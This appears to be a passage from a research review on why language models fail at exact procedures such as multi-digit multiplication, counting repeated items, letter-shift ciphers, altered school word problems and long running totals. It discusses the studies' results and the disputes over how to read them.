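Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) ran a well-known early version of this test in *Faith and Fate*. They drew each problem as a graph of its intermediate values, with arrows showing which values each one depends on. For 7 × 49, the first step is 7 × 9 = 63, which gives a 3 to write and a 6 to carry. Then 7 × 4 = 28, and 28 + 6 = 34, so the answer is 343. The length of the longest chain of arrows is the problem's depth. They also drew graphs for logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and for a dynamic programming problem in which the solver picks numbers from a list to get the largest sum without picking two adjacent numbers.

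Dziri and colleagues tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, dynamic programming and puzzles. The models got 55% and 59% of three-digit multiplications right, and their accuracy on all three tasks fell towards zero as the problems grew. The team then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, 142,000 dynamic programming problems and 41,000 puzzles. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but did much worse on larger ones. Training it on step-by-step solutions gave the same pattern. For multiplication, the team kept training long after accuracy had levelled off, hoping for grokking, in which a model starts to generalise late in training. One of these runs cost $50,000 and brought no improvement on larger problems.

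Their explanation was that the models match fragments of a calculation to fragments seen in training. When GPT-3 answered correctly, the partial calculations behind its answer had appeared in the training data far more often than when it answered wrongly. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because wrong answers would have fewer matches even if the model had learned the rule and sometimes made mistakes applying it. By their formal definition, the fragments come from the steps the model wrote, and a fragment containing a mistake can't match a correct training example.

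The model often made errors in its written steps even when its answer was correct, which is a better sign that it wasn't following the rule. Of its correct answers to four-digit by two-digit multiplications, a size missing from that training run, 82.3% came after steps that contained at least one error.

Later models score far higher on multiplication than the 2023 models did, with or without a chain of thought. These results count against Dziri and colleagues' suggestion that transformers might be inherently unable to do such tasks, at least at these sizes. Their finding about length is harder to check on the newer models, whose training data is secret, but the sharp drop in the accuracy of direct answers between four and five digits offers some support for it.

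### What lets a network go beyond its training lengths

Small networks trained only on arithmetic can sometimes do much better, and the way the numbers are presented makes much of the difference.

Attention by itself ignores word order, so designers add a position encoding to each token to mark its place in the sequence. If the encoding simply numbers the tokens, a network trained on 20-digit sums has never been trained on the higher position numbers in a 50-digit sum. The network also has to work out which digits to add together. In 4,237 + 58, the 8 goes with the 7, although the 8 is the second digit of its number and the 7 is the fourth. In 2024, McLeish and colleagues labelled each digit with its place within its own number. During training they started the labels from random values, so the network was also trained on labels that only longer numbers would need. After training on numbers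 of up to 20 digits, their networks got up to 99% of 100-digit sums right.

The order in which the network writes the digits also matters. If it starts from the left, the first digit of a sum may depend on every column. For example, 4,999 + 5,000 is 9,999, but 4,999 + 5,001 is 10,000. If the network writes the units first, each new digit depends on only one column and one carry.

In 2023, Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a transformer tends to generalize to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. RASP-L is their restricted version of RASP, a language for describing what transformers compute. For example, a network can copy a list of different words by finding the last word it wrote in the original list and writing the word that follows. This short program fails if a word appears more than once, because the last word written then matches several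 places in the list. Their transformers copied longer lists when all the items were different, but failed when items repeated. The conjecture is a rule of thumb about what training tends to find, and nobody has proved it for transformers in general.

Even when models succeed on longer inputs, their success is fragile and depends partly on chance. Yongchao Zhou and colleagues found a combination of digit format and position encoding that let a model add numbers two and a half times as long as those in its training data. But training runs that differed only in their random starting weights or the order of their examples gave very different results on long sums.

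### Why multiplication is harder to learn

According to *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026), standard transformers show almost no ability to multiply numbers longer than those they were trained on, and adding parameters doesn't help.

Each middle digit of a product depends on many pairs of digits. To get the tens digit of 47 × 36, the network has to add 4 × 6 = 24, 7 × 3 = 21 and the 4 carried from 7 × 6 = 42. The sum is 49, so the tens digit is 9. In a product of two four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right depends on four such pairs and the carry.

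*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) examined a network that had learned to multiply four-digit numbers through implicit chain of thought, a method that starts by training on written steps and then gradually removes them. The network had learned to combine all the necessary pairs of digits. Networks trained in the ordinary way, on questions and answers alone, settled into a solution that lacked those connections, and further training did not change it. The researchers fixed this with a small change, adding a second training objective that made the network predict the running sum at each digit. It then learned to multiply without ever seeing the steps written out.

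So ordinary training can fail to teach a network a procedure that it is able to carry out. However, the repair dealt only with numbers of a fixed size, and a network can learn to multiply four-digit numbers without learning to multiply numbers of any length.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency* disputes the diagnosis. In schoolbook multiplication, each step involves two digits and a carry that are close together on the page, so the long distances come from the layout, not from multiplication itself. I don't think the two accounts conflict much.

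A model that reads both numbers in a single row has to connect distant digits, and a different layout or written intermediate steps would remove that need.

### Counting until the count fails

In May 2026, Dai and Fan's *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* tested whether 126 variants of general language models could keep applying one of the simplest rules, counting, as inputs got longer. Each model was shown a string such as "a, a, a, a" and asked how many a's it contained, without using tools. Testing began with strings of 16 random lengths, all around 32 items, and moved on to longer strings as long as the average error stayed below 5%.

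Every model counted almost perfectly up to a certain input length, usually a tiny fraction of its maximum. Beyond that length, its answers jumped to round numbers, most often 500, whatever the true count was.

This first measure accepted small errors, but Dai and Fan's later version, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), requires exact counting. It tests 205 models at every length from one upwards and defines a model's counting capacity as the length beyond which it is wrong more often than right. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% over a range of lengths about a tenth the size of the capacity.

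| Model | Capacity, reasoning off | Capacity, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 445 | 404 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| GPT-5.2 | 113 | 152 |
| GPT-5.5 | 105 | 96 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 72 | 72 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | at least 70 |

Larger models count further. Among the 103 models whose size is public, counting capacity and total parameters had a correlation of 0.69. But the gains are slow and uneven. The median capacity rose from 27 items for models released in 2024 to 56 for those released in 2026, and Claude Opus's capacity fell from about 620 items in version 4.6 to under 160 in version 4.7. Qwen3.5-397B, which gets almost every four-digit multiplication right, loses count at 72 items.

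Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off. The median change in capacity was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. In 16 cases the reasoning model ran out of tokens before it reached a clear limit, and allowing four times as many raised the median gain only to one item. Some models gained a lot, especially DeepSeek's, which count poorly without reasoning.

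Some of the errors are systematic. Past its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave 47 wrong answers, and 32 of them were exactly 100 too low. In those cases, it had lost a hundred but kept the rest of the count.

### The count inside the network

For the May study, Dai and Fan examined the internal values of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The model made its first mistake at 27 items and soon began repeating the answer 60, then 100. While it was counting correctly, the value along one direction in its internal values increased linearly with the number of items. This pattern broke down when the model stopped counting correctly.

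The later version reports a more complicated pattern in six other open models. The signal in the early layers kept rising past the limit, though more slowly, while the signal in the last layer reversed. The early layers still carry some information about the string's length, but the later layers no longer turn it into the right number.

Small models can miscount even very short lists. Asked to count ten repetitions of "apple", Llama 3.2 1B answers 8. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, could read the correct number from the model's internal values at every layer after the initial embedding, and traced the wrong answer to a single block near the end of the network. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, gave seven models lists of 3 to 15 items. Some tended to replace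 odd counts with a nearby even number, while Llama 3.1 70B usually answered too low. When a model was wrong, a probe could still recover the true count 85% to 96% of the time.

A probe may be able to read a count that the model doesn't use, though. If the rest of the prompt stays the same, the number of identical items determines the last token's position, so the probe may be picking up position instead. Dai and Fan tested this kind of signal directly in their six models. Changing it at the final token almost never changed the answer, but shifting it across all the items, halfway through the network, changed the answer in three of the six.

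### Is there really no rule?

In May, Dai and Fan concluded that the models don't apply a learned rule when they count. They compared the models to someone counting on their fingers, who has to guess once the fingers run out.

This description is reasonable for direct answers. The limit is sharp, and it shifts when the symbols change, which should make no difference to a rule for counting. Claude Sonnet 5 counted correctly up to 89 with commas between the a's but only up to 19 with section signs (§). Training hasn't produced a method that works at every length. Fixed depth doesn't explain this failure, because circuits of fixed depth can count.

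The prompt, however, left most models no way to count step by step. It instructed them to "return only one integer with no words, punctuation, or explanation." With reasoning off, a model that obeys must have the total ready when it starts its answer. Its failure is weak evidence that it couldn't apply "add one" repeatedly if it were allowed to write out the steps.

The reasoning models' results are stronger evidence because these models could write before answering. Dai and Fan examined 697 of the models' incorrect attempts. In 434, the final answer didn't follow from the visible reasoning. In 96, the model wrote a numbered list that ran past the true end of the string, and in another 125 the list stopped at a round number. One list reached 1,000 before the model wrote that it still had to count the actual string.

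Numbering fails here for the same reason copying failed in Hattie Zhou and colleagues' experiments. The model can't cross off each "a" in its input, as a person would with a pencil. The 47th "a" looks just like the 48th, so the model can't use a number written beside one of them to find where to continue.

The same models stay accurate for much longer when the items differ. Dai and Fan gave three of them a starting value and a list of amounts to add or subtract. Claude Sonnet 5, which loses count at 89 identical letters, kept an exact running total through at least 320 updates. It also followed a chain of about 300 links, in which each word pointed to the next. These tasks require more than adding one, and a system with no rule to follow could hardly do them. In the later version of the study, Dai and Fan drop the claim that there is no rule. They hypothesize instead that counting measures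 a separate ability to keep track of information that isn't recorded in any single part of the text.

The reasoning models also didn't make the best use of their abilities. Claude Sonnet 5 reproduced the string exactly up to 448 items when asked to copy it into a tool call, five times its counting capacity. If it could number the items while copying them equally well, it could count to several hundred. Dai and Fan don't report asking a model to do this.

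With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often counted in its visible answer despite the instruction to answer directly. When a 128-token limit cut these answers short, its measured capacity was between 39 and 65, the range where it began to write out the count. With room to finish, its measured capacity was between 320 and 424. Its capacity when answering directly is unknown, but writing out the count clearly let it handle much longer inputs, though the count still failed eventually.

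In *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, Zhang, Cao and You (2024) asked GPT-4o mini to count the a's in strings of a's and b's, either directly or by writing a running count after each letter. They added punctuation to the strings so that each letter was a separate token.

| Length of string | Direct answer | Running count |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20 letters | 50.7% | 96.8% |
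| 20–30 letters | 15.8% | 81.6% |
| 30–40 letters | 7.9% | 56.1% |

The running count improved accuracy at every length, though accuracy still fell as the strings grew. But when the letters ran together, so that one token could hold several, the running count lowered accuracy on the longest strings from 6.4% to 2.0%.

Listing works better when each item has something to identify it. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, hid up to 20 different records in long passages and asked models to count them. In passages of 1,000 tokens, the median accuracy of direct answers across 12 pairs of models or settings fell from 100% for three records to 30% for ten and zero for twenty. Reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points over the full range of counts and passage lengths. Just before Qwen3-8B wrote down each record, some of its attention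 heads attended to the next one in the passage. A simple classifier could also identify the running count from the model's internal values 98% of the time, compared with 46% when the model answered directly. The model was using the written list to keep its place in the text. In longer passages it sometimes missed a record, which was enough to make the total wrong.

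## Do familiar wording and likely answers affect results that should not depend on them?

When the models in Dai and Fan's study lost count, they tended to answer with a round number such as 500. Round numbers are more common in text, but that should not affect a count. An ordinary program for counting or decoding works equally well whether its result is a common phrase or gibberish. A language model, however, learns from how often things appear in text, and its training favors using those frequencies even when a rule determines the answer.

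### How a likely word can outweigh a correct one

Suppose a model is decoding a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, wrapping from "z" to "a". It has decoded "She packed the books in a", and the last word is "obt", which stands for "bog". The model decodes imperfectly, so its evidence from the cipher favours "bog" over "box" by only 20 to 1. But suppose "box" is 100 times as common as "bog" after those words. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining evidence with prior expectations, then gives odds of 100 to 20, or 5 to 1, in favour of "box", so the model assigns the wrong word a probability of 83%.

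Leaning towards common words can cause decoding errors, but it lowers a model's average loss on ordinary text when the model's own calculation is uncertain. This preference matters less as the calculation improves. If the evidence favoured "bog" by 10,000 to 1, "bog" would still win by 100 to 1 against a word 100 times as common. With exact decoding, word frequency wouldn't matter. So if a model does better on likely answers, its calculation is probably uncertain, and a better calculation should narrow the gap.

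Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave three small open models random strings of letters and asked how many places a cipher had shifted them. The strings contained no evidence about the answer, so every shift from 0 to 25 was equally plausible, but each model favoured different shifts. Google's Gemma 3 4B strongly favoured one, perhaps because the classic Caesar cipher uses a shift of 3. Cheng and colleagues use Bayes' rule to summarise this behaviour and don't assume that the models apply it internally.

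### Ciphers, reversed sentences and Pig Latin

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted such effects from the way models are trained. (Autoregression is another name for next-token prediction.) They then tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, on 11 tasks. GPT-4's results included these:

| Task | What varied | Likely or common | Unlikely or rare |
|---|---|---|---|
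| Decoding a simple cipher | the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Encoding with a shift of 13 | the input | 21% | 11% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | the version of the rules | 42% | 23% |

Pig Latin is a children's word game that moves the first consonants of a word to the end and adds "ay". Its rarer versions are no harder to apply, but fewer people write about them. Similarly, among ciphers that shift each letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet, a shift of 13 is over 100 times as common in internet text as a shift of 12, and GPT-4 handled 13 much better. In one counting example, GPT-4 was right when the answer was 30 and wrong when the answer was 29, a much rarer number in text.

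These scores are now out of date. McCoy and colleagues also used plain prompts, and they claimed only that some cases are harder for models than others, not that the harder ones are impossible.

Later in 2024, the same team tested OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). The model's accuracy at decoding ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It did nearly as well on rare versions of tasks as on common ones, but only when the tasks were easy. On a harder sorting task, where every word in the list began with "i", it was better at sorting alphabetically than in reverse. It also tended to write more tokens before giving an unlikely answer. When it made acronyms from the second letter of each word instead of the first,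 it still got 99.9% right but used far more tokens.

McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The model may drift towards likely text while it writes each step, or it may favour a line of reasoning because the answer looks plausible.

Spelling out the procedure seems to help most where the task is rare. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B decoded letter-shift ciphers well at shifts of 1, 3 and 13 and less well at other shifts. The paper's method generates written instructions for a task. These raised accuracy more on the uncommon shifts, possibly because they explain what to do when a letter runs past the end of the alphabet. The gains were uneven, and GPT-4o was less accurate with the instructions at a shift of 10.

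The round numbers that models gave in Dai and Fan's experiments suggest that models of 2026 still favor likely answers, but only once they can no longer count reliably.

### School problems with new names and numbers

GSM8K is a widely used set of school-level word problems. Because it is public, a model may have trained on the answers. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) therefore turned 100 of its questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. They gave these to 25 models, which wrote out their steps. Further tests added either two clauses that made the problem harder or one that looked relevant but didn't change the answer.

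| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two harder clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data and weren't capable of genuine logical reasoning.

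Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, objected that most of the drops in the "new names and numbers" column could be due to chance. A model with an 88% chance of answering each question correctly will typically get between about 82 and 94 right out of a hundred. When they analysed each model separately, only three of the 25 did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better. When they analysed the models together, they found weak evidence of a real drop.

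They also noticed that some of the new questions were harder. One original question is about 62 toys, but its template generates totals between 100 and 500. They estimated that the larger numbers alone would lower the accuracy of the small model Phi-3.5-mini on that question by 4.5 percentage points. The model's average drop over all the questions was 5.9 points.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open models, all with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Their analysis took into account that versions of the same question aren't independent. Eight models' scores changed significantly, and for four of those, the larger numbers in the new questions were enough to explain the change. Microsoft's Phi-2 no longer scored lower on the new questions when it wrote Python code and a computer did the calculation,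 so its trouble was probably with the arithmetic.

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that the drops aren't significant under their critics' assumptions, but rejected those assumptions. They argue that a pupil who understands a question should get it right every time if only the names change, so it makes no sense to treat each answer as a weighted coin toss. Gemma 2 9B didn't meet this standard, because it solved some of the original questions but got renamed versions of them wrong.

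Both sides have a point because they measure different things. A drop in the average score would suggest that a model had memorised the original questions, and the evidence of that is weak for most models. Consistency across versions of a question is closer to what reliability means for an exact task, and a model can be inconsistent even if its average stays the same.

### Clauses that change nothing

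The statistical objections don't apply to the irrelevant clauses. Ivanova and colleagues found that these lowered every model's score significantly.

In one example, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The total is still 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. For some models, providing eight solved versions of the same question without the detail about size made little difference.

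It is debatable how many of these answers were failures of reasoning. A reader might assume that a question mentions small kiwis because they shouldn't count. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 forum post, tested this explanation. Apple had not released its questions with irrelevant clauses, so the post used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new clauses for 945 questions. GPT-4o's score fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the new clauses to be truly irrelevant. On the questions with those clauses, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 all scored within two points of their results without the clauses, a difference that could be due to chance.

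Some of the discarded clauses were clearly unfair. One said that three of a basketball player's baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could easily change his total.

The filter may also have removed too much. If language models mistake certain irrelevant clauses for relevant ones, a language model used as a judge may do the same and discard the questions that would have revealed the mistake. Claude Opus, as a second judge, kept 36% of the clauses, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, but the drops were still too small to distinguish from zero.

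GPT-4o is the same 2024 model that Apple tested, so if the new clauses resemble Apple's, much of its original drop came from ambiguous questions, and later progress in models isn't needed to explain the difference. But not every original failure came from a reasonable reading of the question. One question asked what a customer should pay now and mentioned that prices had been 10% lower last year, and o1-preview took 10% off the current prices.

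### Reciting a result instead of running the program

Familiarity can also hide the fact that a model isn't following a procedure. In *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models*, La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues (2024) asked models to work out the output of short programs without running them. GPT-3.5 Turbo often gave the right result for well-known sorting methods such as insertion sort. With less common methods, it wrote out plausible steps but failed even on short lists.

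With lists of 40 numbers, the longest in the test, GPT-3.5 Turbo became accurate again because it had stopped simulating the program. It wrote the numbers in order instead, which La Malfa and colleagues call "lazy execution". This shortcut gives the right answer for any program that sorts correctly, but it would fail if someone reversed one comparison so that the program sorted backwards.

GPT-4 also took shortcuts. It did better than Llama 3 70B on deeply nested loops because it guessed the final result from the pattern, although Llama was better at following simple instructions one after another. A high score on familiar programs is therefore weak evidence that a model executed them. The models relied less on memorised results when the researchers told them to go through each program line by line and record every step. GPT-4's accuracy on simple programs then rose, while Llama's stayed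 the same or fell slightly.

### Errors that people make too

When the likely answer to a cipher or sum is wrong, the error is a coincidence. In some reasoning problems, however, people's usual answer is wrong, so a model trained on their writing may learn the mistake.

*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) compared standard probability exercises with counterintuitive ones that often need only elementary mathematics. Average accuracy was 96% on the standard exercises and 59% on the counterintuitive ones. The study attributes the gap to familiar-looking wording that triggers a familiar but wrong method. Models generally did better with reasoning switched on.

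Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Language Models Produce More Human-Like Errors*, used a theory of human reasoning to generate 383 logic problems, each with a specific mistake that people should tend to make. According to the theory, people keep several possibilities in mind but drop some too early when new information seems to fit another. Here is an example from earlier work on the theory:

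- Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack.
- Sally has a king.
- Does it follow that Mary has an ace?

In that work, 60% of people said yes. The correct answer is no, because Sally could also have a king if the second possibility is the true one.

Richardson and colleagues gave their problems to 38 models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-4.5. The average model got 40.6% right and the best got 91.7%. They measured general capability by scores on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the answers they prefer. More capable models were no better at these problems, with a correlation of 0.004 between Arena score and correctness. But a larger share of their mistakes tended to match the predicted human ones, with a rank correlation of 0.36 between Arena score and that share.

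Reversing the order of the premises doesn't change what follows from them, but it corrected 68% of GPT-4.5's human-like mistakes and half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Some of these answers might have changed on a second attempt even with the premises in their original order.

The study's title overstates its results. Human-like mistakes made up a larger share of stronger models' errors, but stronger models didn't make significantly more of them overall. Richardson and colleagues also chose problems that people were expected to get wrong, asked for succinct answers and limited reasoning models to 2,400 tokens of thinking. Because Arena scores don't measure model size, the study can't isolate the effect of scaling.

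Even so, the results expose a weakness in Gwern's argument that a model must eventually learn logic to keep lowering its loss. The argument works where people write logically, but where they usually commit a fallacy, the best prediction of their text includes it, and a larger model may learn the fallacy more accurately. A model could still learn both the correct rule and the common mistake, but next-token training does not, in general, favor using the rule to answer questions.

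Scaling is therefore more likely to help with ciphers and sums, where a model that calculates more accurately gives fewer likely but wrong answers. Sato's multiplication tests fit this, since the link between how common a product was and whether the model got it right was weaker in larger Qwen2.5 models. For problems that mislead people, a model probably also needs training that rewards correct answers, which is how developers train reasoning models.

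## Why do long procedures fail when each step is easy?

Reasoning models break a hard question into many easy steps, but every step is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, and never repairs an error. It then gets two steps right with probability p × p, and n steps with probability pⁿ. The horizon length H, at which the chance of an error-free run falls to one half, is the solution of p^H = 0.5:

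H = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p)

| Step accuracy | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 36.6% | 0.004% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 6,931 | 100 |

When p is close to 1, H is about 0.69 ÷ (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the horizon.

### One formula, two conclusions

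In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that language models are doomed because their errors compound. If each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. When e is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens is almost never correct. Training can make e smaller, but LeCun argued that it can't stop accuracy from falling as answers get longer, and that the remedy is a model that doesn't produce its output token by token.

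*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws a much more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than a percentage point to a score on single steps but makes the horizon ten times as long. A model family's scores on short tests can therefore seem to level off while the length of the tasks it can finish keeps doubling.

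The two conclusions are compatible. LeCun considered how a fixed model's success rate changes as the task gets longer. Sinha and colleagues considered how a model's horizon, the longest task it can complete at a given success rate, grows as the model improves. Someone with a 500-step procedure only needs a model whose horizon is comfortably longer than 500 steps.

The formula may not describe real models. LeCun's slides include the condition "assuming independence of errors", as quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, where Lex Fridman, the interviewer, asked whether a model might correct itself instead. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra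 but also asks whether errors are independent and impossible to recover from.

The ability to correct mistakes can determine whether a model stays reliable on long tasks. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps but immediately corrects nine in ten of them. Its effective error rate is 0.1%, so its chance of success falls to 50% after 693 steps instead of 69, and still approaches zero as the task gets longer. If the model can also recover from an older mistake, with a 10% chance at every later step, its chance of being on the right track levels off at about 99%, however long the task is.

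GPT-5's results on long multiplications suggest that LeCun's version, in which every token risks an unrecoverable error, is too pessimistic. With maximal reasoning, the model averaged 8,749 tokens per problem and got 97.8% of the problems right. If every token carried the same risk of an unrecoverable error, it would have to be about 1 in 390,000. It seems more likely that most tokens weren't critical and that the model corrected some of its mistakes.

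### A running total

Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure execution alone, so they gave the models the plan and the knowledge they needed. The prompt contained a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. On every turn the researchers named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and reply with only the new total. If the first four words are "alarm" (88), "coach" (−31), "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), the correct replies are 88, 57, −7 and −39.

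In a test of seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, all except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would make a mistake within 15 turns in about half of its runs.

Accuracy on the first turn overstates the models' ability, because the total starts at zero and there is nothing to add. But the models were also nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two given numbers. They made more errors when they had to do both and keep a running total.

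Larger models in each family completed clearly more steps before failing, even though knowing more could not have helped them. This is good evidence that scaling improves execution itself. Sinha and colleagues didn't try to fit a scaling law to the trend because they had only three or four model sizes per family.

### Errors that breed errors

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, although the simple formula assumes it stays constant. Carrying a wrong total forward doesn't by itself explain the drop, because a turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

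To find out why long procedures fail, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with totals, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured its accuracy on turn 100. When all the earlier replies were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were still nearly perfect. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong totals rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

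Increasing model size removed most of the accuracy loss caused by longer conversations, but it didn't remove self-conditioning, the tendency of a model to make more errors when its earlier errors are in the conversation. This makes sense if models continue text in the same style. A conversation full of wrong sums is more likely to continue with another wrong sum, and a larger model may be better at picking up that pattern.

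Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on showed no such effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to favor correct answers over likely continuations. The software also deleted their earlier reasoning, so they worked out each turn from scratch, which may have mattered too. Asking Gemma 3 models to think step by step did not remove the effect. Showing Gemma 3 12B only the most recent turns helped, but that works only when the latest total contains everything the next step needs.

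The researchers also read annotated failures from three existing benchmarks for agents, which are models that act through tools such as a web browser. They judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, for example an agent repeating a search that had already failed. These judgements are subjective, so the controlled experiment is much stronger evidence.

### Many steps in one answer

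A further test gave each model all the words at once and measured the longest list it could add up with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, which has 670 billion parameters, failed within four steps when it answered directly. Its reasoning version, R1, managed more than 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 steps, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176.

If errors were independent, completing 2,176 steps 80% of the time would mean making about one error per 10,000 steps. This figure is rough because the researchers ran each of the leading models only 20 to 50 times. R1 did much better than V3 because it wrote out its steps and was trained to use them. This helped far more than greater size helped the models that answered directly.

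A list of numbers can be added in parallel, so a future model might learn to do it without writing out any steps. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with products of two-by-two matrices, for which theorists expect no such shortcut. No model could multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but with it the models again handled much longer chains.

### Errors that accumulate in attention

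Raju and Netrapalli propose a different pattern, in which a model's accuracy is almost perfect up to a certain length and then falls quickly. They imagine a small transformer that performs the task without error, and assume that a real model behaves like a copy of it with slightly wrong parameters, so its attention gives a little weight to tokens it should ignore.

These small errors usually do no harm, because the output layer picks the token closest to the network's result. The model writes a wrong token only when the total error exceeds a threshold, τ. Raju and Netrapalli assume that the largest error in a run has q independent components. Each follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σc, where c is the length of the task. The error grows in proportion to c because the inputs consist of similar tokens, such as digits, and the same slight mistake on each one adds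 up instead of cancelling out.

The accuracy a is then the chance that the error stays below the threshold:

a = P(Z₁² + Z₂² + … + Z_q² < q ÷ (rc²))

Here each Z is a standard normal variable, and r = qσ²/τ² measures the noise relative to the threshold. Raju and Netrapalli interpret q as roughly the number of plausible ways to go wrong. They write the formula with gamma functions as a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) ÷ Γ(q/2), which allows q to be a fraction. When q is 2, the formula reduces to a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

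The next table compares this formula with constant step accuracy when both give 50% success at the same length.

| Length, relative to the 50% point | Constant step accuracy | Attention formula, q = 2 | Attention formula, q = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 84% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| One half | 71% | 94% | 99% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Double | 25% | 16% | 7% |
| Four times | 6% | 4% | 0.5% |

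Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all with reasoning turned on. The eight tasks included reversing lists, adding decimal and binary numbers, multiplying 7,869 by increasingly long numbers, and listing moves in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. For several tasks the prompt spelled out the algorithm, so a model's failure on those tasks can't be due to not knowing the procedure.

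The formula fitted most of the results well, including the early plateau that pⁿ lacks. It overestimated Flash's accuracy on short lists, and it did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Pro switches between methods depending on the length of the numbers. When they made it follow one prescribed method, the formula fitted again, but with a q of 0.56, which is hard to interpret because q is meant to be the number of ways of going wrong.

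Raju and Netrapalli state that independent errors per token don't fit the data well, but they publish no side-by-side comparison. Their formula also has two adjustable parameters, while pⁿ has one. The data don't establish the proposed mechanism either, because an error that grew with the square root of the length, as it would if the small mistakes partly cancelled, fitted about as well. They preferred proportional growth because it gave values of q that were easier to interpret.

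The theory did suggest that labelling each digit with its place would help, by making attention less likely to confuse similar digits. Raju and Netrapalli had Flash rewrite the numbers as polynomials, which label the hundreds digit, for example, with x². Their fitted parameters imply that this raised Flash's 50% point for multiplying by 7,869 from about 8 digits to 17, compared with 12 for Pro with the ordinary prompt. Labelling digits can therefore help more than using a larger model.

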